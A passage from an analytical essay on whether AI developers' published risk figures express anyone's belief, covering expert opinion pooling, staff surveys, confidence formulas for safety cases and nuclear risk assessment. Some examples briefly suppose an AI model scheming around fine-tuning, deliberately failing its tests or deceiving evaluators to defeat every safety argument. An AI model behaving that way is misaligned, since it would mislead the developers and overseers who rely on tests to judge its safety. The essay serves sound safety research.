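An obvious repair is to let each expert work through the whole argument and average only their final answers, which gives 9%. But if the developer also publishes the leaf averages, its figures are 50%, 50% and 9%, and two independent conditions at 50% would give 25%. As a single set of beliefs, these figures imply that the conditions are not independent. If the attacker gets past the safeguards, the chance that the attack works is 9/50, or 18%, rather than 50%. Neither expert thinks the conditions are connected. But the connection makes sense for an outsider who doesn't know which expert to trust, because a breach of the safeguards would suggest that the first expert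 was right, and she thinks the attack is hard.

With two experts, geometric pooling multiplies their probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Each of the two conditions can hold or fail, so there are four outcomes. The first expert gives 9% to both holding, 81% to only the first, 1% to only the second and 9% to neither, and the second expert swaps the 81% and the 1%. The square root of each product is 9%, so each outcome gets 25% after rescaling. This keeps the conditions independent, but it raises the probability that both hold to 25%, even though each expert put it at 9%.

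Multiplicative pooling treats the experts' opinions as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose both began with even odds on each condition and then learned different things. Her evidence favours a breach of the safeguards by 9 to 1, and his counts against it by 9 to 1, so the two cancel out. The same happens with the second condition, and the result is again 25%.

| Pooling rule | Attacker gets past the safeguards | Attack works | Both |
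|---|---|---|---|
| Average at the leaves, then multiply | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Average the experts' conclusions | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| Geometric, over the four outcomes | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Multiplicative, from even odds | 50% | 50% | 25% |

If the experts have different evidence, 25% may be what both would believe after discussing it properly. If they have the same evidence and one has misread it, the answer is 9%, whichever expert made the mistake. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2016), also argue that the right rule depends on where the opinions came from. They favour geometric pooling when the experts share their information and multiplicative pooling when each has private information, and they defend averaging only as a fair procedure.

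A developer that publishes 25% without asking why its two experts disagree is not reporting anyone's belief. It could check fairly easily whether the number should count as a belief by asking both experts if they accept it.

### How other fields collect expert probabilities

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. An organiser sends round a summary of the answers, often with the reasons for them, and the experts can then revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity stops the most senior person from setting the answer. In an early experiment that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their answers differed by a factor of about 100 at first and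 about two by the end. Experts may converge like this because their reasoning improves, or because they can see the middle of the group's answers and move towards it.

Roger Cooke's method, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), gives more weight to experts who have done well on test questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn, but the experts don't know. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Experts get weight if their ranges contain the truth about that often and are narrow enough to be informative. Some experts get no weight. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 such studies in 2017, and in most of them weighting experts by performance worked better than weighting them equally.

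Cooke's experts agree beforehand to a fair method and accept its output as the group's answer, which is close to a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. Cooke does not claim that this answer is what the experts believe. Good test questions are hard to find for AI. An organiser could ask experts how an unreleased AI model will score on a hacking test, but someone who predicts test scores well may be no better than others at predicting catastrophes.

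The most relevant precedent comes from the study of earthquake hazards. In the 1980s, two American research organisations estimated the hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States and got very different answers for the same sites. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) examined why and concluded in 1997 that many of the worst problems with such studies lay in how they used experts. Under its procedure, an expert may first argue for a favourite theory as a "proponent", but must then act as an "evaluator" and weigh all the credible theories fairly. A team or a facilitator combines the evaluations while a review panel observes. The procedure aims to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the views that the informed technical community would hold if it had done the study.

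The experts in a SSHAC study don't have to agree on the answer, only that the final distribution fairly represents informed opinion. Reporting that distribution is more honest than reporting an average, which can hide large disagreements. Suppose nine experts put a risk at 1 in 100,000 and a tenth puts it at 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the nine experts' estimate, and it comes almost entirely from the tenth. The median is 1 in 100,000, and would stay there even if the tenth expert became certain of disaster. A developer that published the whole spread would let readers see that the decision depends on whether the tenth expert is right, but it would still have to say which part of the spread it acts on.

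### A panel of language models

All of these methods take a lot of experts' time, and another panel may give different answers. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with an AI model to estimate probabilities for leaves that depend on judgements about the future, such as whether a company's executives would take a dangerous system offline within a day. They ran a Delphi panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model OpenAI released in 2024, and assigned the copies 40 professional roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst.

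Barrett and colleagues set the models' randomness high to get varied answers, and each copy gave a probability. If the standard deviation of the answers was 10 percentage points or more, every copy received a summary of the round and answered again, for up to five rounds. Barrett and colleagues then took a weighted average, giving more weight to copies whose answers had changed little between rounds.

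The test used 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after 1 December 2023. GPT-4o-mini's training data ended that October. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the Metaculus forecasters and better calibrated, meaning that events the panel called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. This was true even though some of the forecasters could use more than six months of later news. The panel was wrong more often when the copies disagreed more, though this result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

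This is a decent result for a small model, but calibration is only part of forecasting. If 40% of the events happen, someone who answers "40%" to every question is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the likely events from the unlikely ones. The panel also differed most from the human forecasters on questions about politics and organisations, where the outcome depended on strategic decisions. Whether executives would shut down a profitable system is that kind of question.

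Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters for the cyber safety case. It gave 67% to the doubt that developers have an incentive not to shut systems down, 73% to the doubt that attackers' own data could undermine the tests, and 19% to the doubt that AI models scheme and get around fine-tuning. It gave the other five between 62% and 71%. Over ten runs, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 points, which Barrett and colleagues count as a benefit. But consistent answers can still be wrong. Averaging helps when people make different mistakes, and 50 copies of one AI model will share most of theirs, even with different job titles.

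It is hard to call the output anybody's belief. The 50 experts do not exist, and whether a language model has beliefs is a separate dispute. Barrett and colleagues chose the prompts, the randomness and the weights, but they don't present 67% as their own opinion. A newer AI model would probably forecast better, but its figure still wouldn't be the developer's belief until the developer adopted it. A company that thought there was a 67% chance that its incentives would interfere with a shutdown would hand the decision to somebody with other incentives instead of relying on its shutdown plan. The company also has better evidence on this question than any panel, because it can ask its executives what they intend to do.

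### Asking the staff

For its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its employees about what its AI models can do, rather than how dangerous they are. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey. The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

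Five of the 16 at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, had come to think less of the AI model's abilities. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers. It would not have contacted an employee who had ticked "unlikely" by mistake, so the corrections could only make the result more reassuring. Anthropic also said in the survey's title and opening lines that it would use the survey to help decide whether it could rule out a dangerous level of capability.

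METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write any percentage. It also doubts that people judge these things well. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them about 19% slower.

Anthropic later surveyed 18 employees about Claude Mythos Preview. One of them thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, according to the forum post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. This doesn't mean the company's average credence was 1 in 18, because the other 17 might each have given that a 40% chance or none at all.

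### What staff say in public

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, quotes him as claiming that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that people there believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

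Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Marks stressed that he was speaking for himself. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that Hubinger's figure was also a personal estimate, not a company forecast.

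Many people suspect that such statements are advertising, since a technology that could end the world must be powerful. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. That makes his sincerity more credible but doesn't make him representative, because people who resign or post about extinction are likely to be more worried than those who keep quiet. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development deliberately. The letter shows that concern is widespread, but not how probable the signatories think extinction is, since someone might sign at 1% or at 50%.

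The wording of the question also matters. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance to AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause such an outcome, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Either some people answered inconsistently or the two questions went to different people, and in both cases the two figures do not represent one coherent group belief.

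### One AI model today, or all AI for ten years

Hubinger's 10% and Anthropic's "low" describe different risks, so they don't show that the company publishes one belief while its staff hold another. Anthropic's August rating covers harm from misalignment in the AI models it had by mid-July. Hubinger was estimating the chance that any AI, from any developer, kills all humans in the next ten years, and most of the AI systems his estimate covers do not exist yet.

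Maxwell says he considers the risk from existing AI models low. He was one of the two internal reviewers of the pilot report in 2025, and their review endorsed the "very low" rating. Bowman recalls in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the internal review team disputed some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay he adapted in 2025 from a document for his colleagues, Hubinger explains why he expects things to get worse. He thought most current models were "pretty well aligned", partly because people could still read what the models did and spot problems. He was most worried about training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, as an AI chief executive would have to, because such training rewards gathering resources and power. In early 2024 he had given a 20–25% chance that it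 would prove a catastrophic problem. By the time of the essay, he thought developers had hardly begun this kind of training. The 20–25% estimate is for a third proposition, with no deadline and no mention of extinction, so it can't be compared directly with his later 10% either.

The same person can easily hold both views. Suppose someone thinks that AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone this year, and that the chance will double every year. Over ten years the total is just under 10%, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the last three years. That person could honestly sign a report that rates this year's risk as very low and also tell a journalist that AI may well kill us all.

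The public statements therefore don't show whether Anthropic's ratings are sincere, because hardly anyone at the company has publicly given a probability for the outcome being rated. Anthropic could ask its safety staff how likely the AI models in the current report are to contribute to a catastrophe in the next 12 months, let them answer anonymously with any percentage, and publish the spread of answers next to the official rating. If most answers were around 1 in 10,000, we would have good reason to read "low" as the staff's belief, but if many were above 1 in 100, Anthropic would have to explain whose belief the rating expresses.

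## How is confidence in the parts turned into confidence in the whole?

Even when one person supplies every probability in a safety case, she usually gives them for the lowest-level claims, and somebody then calculates the probability of the top claim. The choice of formula can affect the result more than the evidence does. Bloomfield and Rushby list seven formulas. For someone who is 90%, 85% and 80% confident in three sub-claims, the results range from 55% to 99.7%.

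### Seven leaves at 95%

Suppose an argument has seven leaves, all of which must be true for it to work, and an engineer is 95% sure of each. If the leaves are independent, so that learning the truth about one would tell her nothing about the others, she can multiply:

P(all seven true) = 0.95⁷ ≈ 70%.

Leaves are often not independent, because the same team may have run several of the tests or made the same mistake in all of them. She can still add up her doubts. She has a 5% doubt about each leaf, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 7 × 5% = 35%, and the chance that all are true is at least 65%. It is exactly 65% if no two leaves can be false together. At the other extreme, a single mistake would make all seven false and nothing else could make any of them false. The chance that all are true is then 95%, and it can't be higher, because seven claims together are never more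 likely than the least likely of them. These limits are the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

An engineer who knows why the leaves might fail together can get a more exact answer from a Bayesian network. This is a diagram with arrows from each uncertain thing to whatever depends on it. She gives the probability of each item for every combination of the items that point to it (its parents), and software multiplies these:

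P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

For example, all seven leaves might depend on the AI model not deliberately failing its tests. Suppose she is 95% sure that it isn't. If she is right, each leaf has a 98% chance of being true, and if she is wrong, each has only a 38% chance. Each leaf on its own still has a 95% chance of being true, but the chance that all seven are true is now 0.95 × 0.98⁷ + 0.05 × 0.38⁷, or about 82%.

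These are all probabilities that the argument holds, and the top claim can be true even if the argument fails. An AI model may be harmless even if the developer tested it badly. So 70% is only a lower limit on the engineer's confidence that the system is safe, and she could consistently be 99% confident. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, calculate only this lower limit because they think it is usually impossible to estimate reliably how likely a conclusion is when some of its premises are false. Their choice is reasonable, but a developer that published the lower limit as its belief would be understating its confidence.

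### What 95% at the top requires

Barrett and colleagues tried these calculations on a small part of the cyber-misuse case, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. Three sub-claims support it: the developer detects the attack within one day, revises the safety case within five more days, and shuts the system down within one day of the top claim becoming false. The calculation has seven components. Three are judgements of how well the evidence supports each sub-claim, three are side-claims about that evidence, and the last is a side-claim that the three sub-claims together are enough to establish the seven-day claim.

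They first used made-up probabilities, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence. Multiplying the probabilities gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. Adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 100% gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. If all seven components have the same probability p, multiplying requires p⁷ = 0.95, so p is 99.27%. Adding up doubts requires 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p is 99.29%. Either way, the developer has to be about 99.3% sure of each component, including what its own managers will do in an emergency. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult. The fragment is only a small part of the case, and 95% may be far too low when the possible harm is catastrophic.

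They caution that the result applies only to a structure in which every component has to hold and all are independent. (Adding up doubts doesn't require independence, although they write that it does.) Confidence might be higher if several different arguments supported the same claim, or if the top claim itself contained a probability. They also doubt that the sub-claims are independent, since monitoring and shutdown may share staff and budget.

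Bloomfield and Rushby later answered part of this worry. The second sub-claim is about revising the safety case within five days of *detecting* an attack, so its probability already assumes that detection has worked. The chain rule then makes multiplication exact:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

This works only if the people who estimated the probabilities understood them that way. Someone asked only how likely the company is to revise its safety case on time may have been thinking of something else.

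### Why Assurance 2.0 puts probability last

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, doesn't allow anyone to calculate confidence in an argument until it has passed two other examinations.

Assessors first check the logic. At each step, the sub-claims and the side-claim together should guarantee the claim above them, and the assessors have to judge that each of these is in fact true. They also check that the evidence can distinguish a true claim from a false one. One measure of this, which comes from the statistician I. J. Good, is

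log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)].

It is zero when the evidence is equally likely either way, in which case the evidence is useless however impressive it looks.

People then search for defeaters. While a defeater is open, the claim it challenges and every claim above it, including the top-level claim, count as unsupported. The developer has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. The aim is an argument so well supported that no credible new information would change the verdict.

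Bloomfield and Rushby treat probability as secondary partly because a good average can hide a broken step in the argument, and someone who has calculated 90% may stop looking for it. They also found that their own earlier rules, which multiplied probabilities or added up doubts, gave very low figures for any large argument and took almost no account of its structure. They still see uses for numbers, such as comparing two arguments, finding the weakest part of one, or deciding how much evidence a less dangerous component needs. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend probabilities mainly for less critical systems, but an AI system that might cause a catastrophe is among the most critical.

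A high probability can rest on little evidence, as an example from Bloomfield and Rushby shows. They built a Bayesian network for software testing, with inputs they describe as "plucked from the air". In this model, a correct program passes the tests about 99% of the time, and an incorrect one passes 33% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the program is correct is 99.5%, but the inputs imply that it was already 98.5% before the test. The pass only tripled the odds, so almost all the confidence came from the initial assumptions.

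### NASA's examination of twelve techniques

Other researchers have been more willing to calculate overall confidence with a formula. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve published techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory (which separates disbelief from lack of evidence) or a related method, and one used weighted averages.

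For each technique, they tried to reproduce the example its inventors had published. They then changed the example to see whether the answer stayed plausible, keeping the inventors' weights and settings where they could, so that nobody could easily blame an implausible answer on badly chosen inputs. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for this test.

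In Graydon and Holloway's first kind of counterexample, part of the evidence is missing but the overall score barely changes. A technique by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues scores how sufficient the evidence is for each hazard and averages the scores. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards. The developer claims to have eliminated 20 of them and gives a formal proof for each. The overall score was 0.80. Graydon and Holloway then supposed that somebody had entered the wrong premises for one proof, so it proved nothing useful about its hazard, and they cut that hazard's score from 0.80 to 0.05. The overall score fell only to 0.77, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable.

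Graydon and Holloway next merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. The bad proof is now one of three items instead of one of 21, so it counts for much more. They report that the score falls to 0.079, which makes the argument unacceptable. This seems to be an arithmetic slip, because they divided by 21 instead of three. Dividing by three gives 0.56, which would probably still pass. But a fall from 0.77 to 0.56 is still large for a change in how the hazards are grouped.

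A technique by Lukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski has the opposite fault, because it multiplies the confidence levels of the parts. In Graydon and Holloway's example, an assessor is certain that four of 20 hazards are under control, has very high confidence about 13 and high confidence about three. The technique gives "very low confidence" that the system is safe. It gives the same result when the assessor is certain about 19 hazards and has almost no evidence about the other. A developer that rejected the second system on this basis would also have to reject the first.

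The most striking counterexample is about hazards that nobody listed. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues had used a Bayesian network to calculate 89.5% confidence that a system was safe, given 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Graydon and Holloway reduced the 85% to 0.1%, and the confidence that the system was safe fell only to 86.4%. By this calculation, somebody almost certain that the developer had missed hazards would still be 86% confident that the system was safe.

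Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody can justify using one of these techniques to decide whether to deploy a critical system until research has shown directly that the technique's results can be trusted. A counterexample doesn't prove that a technique is usually wrong, and they accept that an imperfect technique could still beat the alternatives on average. But they put the burden of proof on the inventors, who had hardly tested their techniques. The best evidence came from an experiment with 31 students. Their judgements differed from one technique's results by roughly one category on a verbal scale, about as much as they differed from the students' own earlier answers. However, the inventors had tuned the technique using the same students' answers.

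### Bloomfield and Rushby's new rules

In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby dropped the idea of using one formula for the whole argument. They ask assessors to imagine all the ways in which a claim could be false. Each sub-claim rules some of these out, and confidence in the claim is the probability of everything except what remains. The formula then depends on how the sub-claims share this work:

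| How the sub-claims are related | Formula | Result for 90%, 85% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, and all must hold | Add up the doubts | 55% |
| Independent, and all must hold | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the ones before | Chain rule, with 89% and 95% for the second and third given the earlier ones | 76.1% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | Average | 85% |
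| Each covers a separate part, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| One covers everything the others do | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each covers the whole problem in an independent way | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The last formula gives 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) = 0.997. Assessors then multiply this result by their confidence in the side-claim, for example that the parts are separate and together cover everything.

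This is more sensible than treating every argument alike. But assessors now have to decide how the sub-claims are related, and that decision can change the overall confidence by more than 40 percentage points.

### Does the new method escape the counterexamples?

In a March 2026 revision, Bloomfield and Rushby repeat their claim that their method is not susceptible to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. The claim is true of some of the counterexamples.

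The method handles the incomplete list of hazards well. Completeness is a side-claim, so the method multiplies confidence in it by confidence in the rest of the argument. With 90% confidence in the rest of Zhao's argument, 85% confidence that the list is complete gives 76.5% overall, and 0.1% gives 0.09%. The 0.09% still isn't a belief about safety, since a system with an incomplete list of hazards may well be safe, but it correctly shows that the argument has become worthless.

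Averaging can hide a sub-claim that has very low confidence. With 19 hazards at 95% and one at 5%, the average is still 90.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assessors would never judge such a sub-claim to be true, so they would stop and repair the argument before calculating anything. That is a good reason to examine the argument first, because the method relies on that examination to catch weaknesses the average would hide.

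A less extreme case is harder to catch. Suppose the assessors are only 60% sure that the developer has dealt with the twentieth hazard, and they just about accept that it has. The average is 93%, but they can't be 93% sure that the developer has dealt with all 20 hazards when they are only 60% sure about one of them. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that probabilities help assessors to notice such weak spots. This is right for an assessor who looks at all 20 figures, but a board that sees only the average will miss the weak one.

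Averaging gives a proper degree of belief when exactly one of several situations will arise. If a system will face either calm or stormy weather, our confidence that it will cope is the average of our confidence in each case, weighted by how likely each is. Hazards are different because a developer usually has to deal with all of them.

The regrouping problem is the most difficult. In Graydon and Holloway's version for averages, an argument has two sub-claims, held with 95% and 50% confidence, which average 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten smaller claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived and say that a tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole campaign, so the ten figures should be lower.

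That is true when we split the evidence for one claim, but splitting the claim itself has the opposite effect. If we are 95% sure that ten hazards are all under control, we must be at least 95% sure about each of them. If they are independent, we should be about 99.5% sure of each. The average then rises to 95%, so correcting the confidences makes the distortion worse.

The weighted formula can avoid this problem if assessors set the weights by risk, but the simple average cannot. If the original sub-claim covered half of the risk, its ten pieces should share that half, and with 95% confidence in each piece the result stays at 72.5%. The weights are further judgements, which someone has to justify.

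### Arguments with more than one leg

The largest gains in confidence come from supporting the same claim in separate ways, which engineers call a multi-legged argument. If two independent legs each leave 10% doubt, together they leave 1%. Barrett and colleagues had this in mind when they suggested that other structures might do better than their seven components.

Independence matters even more here. If two legs each give 49% confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate 74% for the pair, which assumes the legs are independent. The true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they rule out the same doubts, to 98%, if they rule out entirely different ones. Shared assumptions made it more likely that all seven leaves were true, as that argument required, but here they remove the protection that a second leg was supposed to give, because both legs can fail together. Anthropic's four reasons for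 doubting pervasive misalignment have this weakness. If there is a 5% chance that an AI model can defeat every leg by deception, adding more legs of the same kind won't reduce doubt about the argument below 5%.

Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for legs, adding a second leg can lower confidence. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a second leg, automated analysis of the code, gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts, 5% and 10%, leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. They then multiply by 90% for the side-claim that the two legs are different enough, which leaves 89.5%. They comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low, but here the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone. If the side-claim is false, the engineer still has her test results, so a better calculation is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or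 about 99%.

A second leg can reduce confidence for good reasons. Bev Littlewood and David Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007), used a Bayesian network to study an idealised argument that combined testing with formal verification. In one plausible case, the second leg cut doubt to a third of its previous level. But they also found cases in which entirely favourable results from the second leg lowered overall confidence. This can happen when a result seems too good and makes people suspect a fault that would also undermine the first leg. Bloomfield and Rushby's 89.5% instead comes only from treating the first leg as useless whenever the two legs are not diverse enough.

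### What practitioners do

People who build safety cases rarely use any of these formulas. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on cases for real systems. All 19 had relied on some form of review, 12 had searched for defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system. Thirteen had a negative opinion of such methods and one had a positive one. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional contacts, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

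Several objections are about belief. One participant did not trust people to turn what they understood about a process into a number. Another imagined telling a regulator that he was 86% confident a system wouldn't harm anyone, and then having to prove the 86%. Some thought "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people who trust numbers elsewhere in engineering would trust this one too.

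Choosing the numbers can also take a lot of work. Diemert and colleagues describe a recent technique that requires four numbers for each leaf and at least three for every other claim. A real case can have about 500 elements, so somebody would have to choose at least 1,500 numbers, and probably not all of them would be considered opinions.

The practitioners were more positive about defeaters. One said his organisation first searched for defeaters after writing several safety cases for its product, and found about 25 problems nobody had noticed, around 12 of which were hard to fix. A formula would not have found them, because nobody can assign a probability to a problem they haven't thought of.

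Sunil Nair and colleagues, who invented one of the techniques in the NASA study, got a more favourable result when they surveyed 21 safety experts. After watching a presentation about the technique, 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. But as Graydon and Holloway point out, people in such surveys may try to please the researchers, and the experts had no data on whether the technique worked.

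### One engineer, two layouts

Suppose an engineer divides a safety argument into three claims, feels 95% sure of each, and multiplies to get 86% confidence in the whole argument. A colleague then divides the same argument into ten smaller claims. The engineer has learned nothing new about the system, but she again feels 95% sure of each claim, and multiplying now gives 60%.

If her beliefs were perfectly consistent, she would give each of the smaller claims about 98.5%, because they are easier to satisfy, and the chain rule would then give 86% for both layouts. But few people can feel the difference between 95% and 98.5%, and "95%" often just means "I'm fairly sure". Splitting the argument into more claims makes the calculation multiply more of these small errors.

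Nešić and colleagues have a similar problem with their Bayesian network. When they tested it on the NASA counterexamples, it handled hidden gaps in the evidence well, since one missing piece cut the belief in safety to about 6%. But with all the evidence in place, the belief fell from 81% for a system with two hazards to 56% for one with 20. They defend this on the grounds that more hazards, with some doubt about each, should mean more doubt overall. That is right if the 18 extra hazards are new. But if an analyst has only divided the original two more finely and kept the same confidence in each piece, the belief falls even though the system hasn't changed.

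Graydon and Holloway suggest measuring the effect by having several people each write an acceptable argument for the same system. If a technique gave substantially different figures for these arguments, it might be too sensitive to layout to be trusted.

A simpler check is to ask the engineer directly how sure she is of the top claim. Suppose she says 90% and the calculation gives 60%. She may decide that the calculation has exposed doubts she had been ignoring, and lower her figure. Or she may keep the 90% because she decides that the layout exaggerated her doubts, or that the system would probably be safe even if a step failed. In either case, we learn what she believes from her answer after seeing the calculation.

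Assurance 2.0 allows this kind of judgement, because assessors may multiply the confidence at any step by a factor of their choice. Barrett and colleagues report that assessors may even override the calculated figure, and recommend that they at least justify doing so. If an assessor adjusts the factors until the top number matches what she already thought, the published number will express her real belief, but readers will be wrong to think that she derived it from the leaves.

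## What did nuclear power and spaceflight learn from putting numbers on accidents?

In the early 1970s, no large commercial reactor in the United States had melted its core, so nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of a meltdown without any past cases to count. But they could count smaller failures, such as broken pumps, stuck valves and power cuts. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) uses these smaller failures to calculate the chance of a major accident.

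### A reactor on paper

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose a large cooling pipe in a reactor breaks about once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling should then start, and if it doesn't, the core melts. A containment building should keep the radioactivity in, but it fails in one melt out of 10.

To find the chance that the emergency cooling fails, the analyst draws a fault tree, which starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes. Here the cooling fails if its power supply fails, which has a chance of 1 in 10,000, or if both of its pumps fail. Each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. Adding the two causes gives a 2 in 10,000 chance that the cooling fails, and the event tree then looks like this:

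| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | 1/1,000 × 0.9998 | About 1 in 1,000 years |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | 1/1,000 × 0.0002 × 0.9 | About 1 in 5.6 million years |
| Cooling fails, containment fails | 1/1,000 × 0.0002 × 0.1 | 1 in 50 million years |

A real PRA does this for a great many starting events and adds up the results.

The small numbers depend on the pumps failing independently. Suppose one pump failure in 10 has a cause that also disables the other pump, perhaps because the same technician fitted the same wrong part to both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The chance of losing both pumps rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, and a core melt becomes six times as likely, although each pump is as reliable as before. A common-cause failure happened in 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, when a worker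 looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the material around some cables. The fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling at once, and the operators had to improvise to keep the core covered with water.

### A probability of a frequency

Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), define risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? They write the answer as a list,

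risk = {⟨s₁, p₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, p₂, x₂⟩, …},

where each s is a scenario, p is its probability and x is the damage. Unlike Anthropic's measure of expected harm, this list distinguishes a certain death from a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths.

Kaplan and Garrick also separate frequency from probability. A frequency is how often something happens over many trials, such as years of running a reactor. A probability is how sure somebody is. An analyst who doesn't know the frequency can therefore have a probability distribution over it. For example, she might give a 60% chance that a reactor's core melts once in 100,000 years, a 30% chance that it melts once in 10,000, and a 10% chance that it melts once in 1,000. The average is

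0.6/100,000 + 0.3/10,000 + 0.1/1,000 ≈ 1/7,400,

which should be her credence that the core will melt in the coming year. It is about 14 times the frequency she thinks most likely, and most of it comes from the possibility she considers least likely. So a PRA can express a belief, provided that the distributions in it are ones that somebody holds.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, was the first large probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years, and the work cost about $4 million. The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and thought their probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. They expected most melts to hurt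 nobody outside the plant. They calculated that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, and that a meteor would do so about as often.

Members of Congress had misgivings, especially about the executive summary, and the commission appointed a review group that included both critics and defenders of the study. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the basic method sound and the study a substantial advance. They could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands were too narrow. Rasmussen's team had pushed the estimates up by giving no credit for operators who improvise, as they did at Browns Ferry, and down by handling common-cause failures badly and perhaps missing some accidents.

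One calculation shows why. The team needed the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail to enter the reactor core. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail 1 time in a trillion. If 1 in 100 single-rod failures also involves the other two rods, all three fail 1 time in a million. The team had no good way to choose between these two estimates, so it took their geometric mean, 1 in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They noted that an ordinary average would have given roughly 1 in a million, and that the team had not carried this uncertainty through to the final result.

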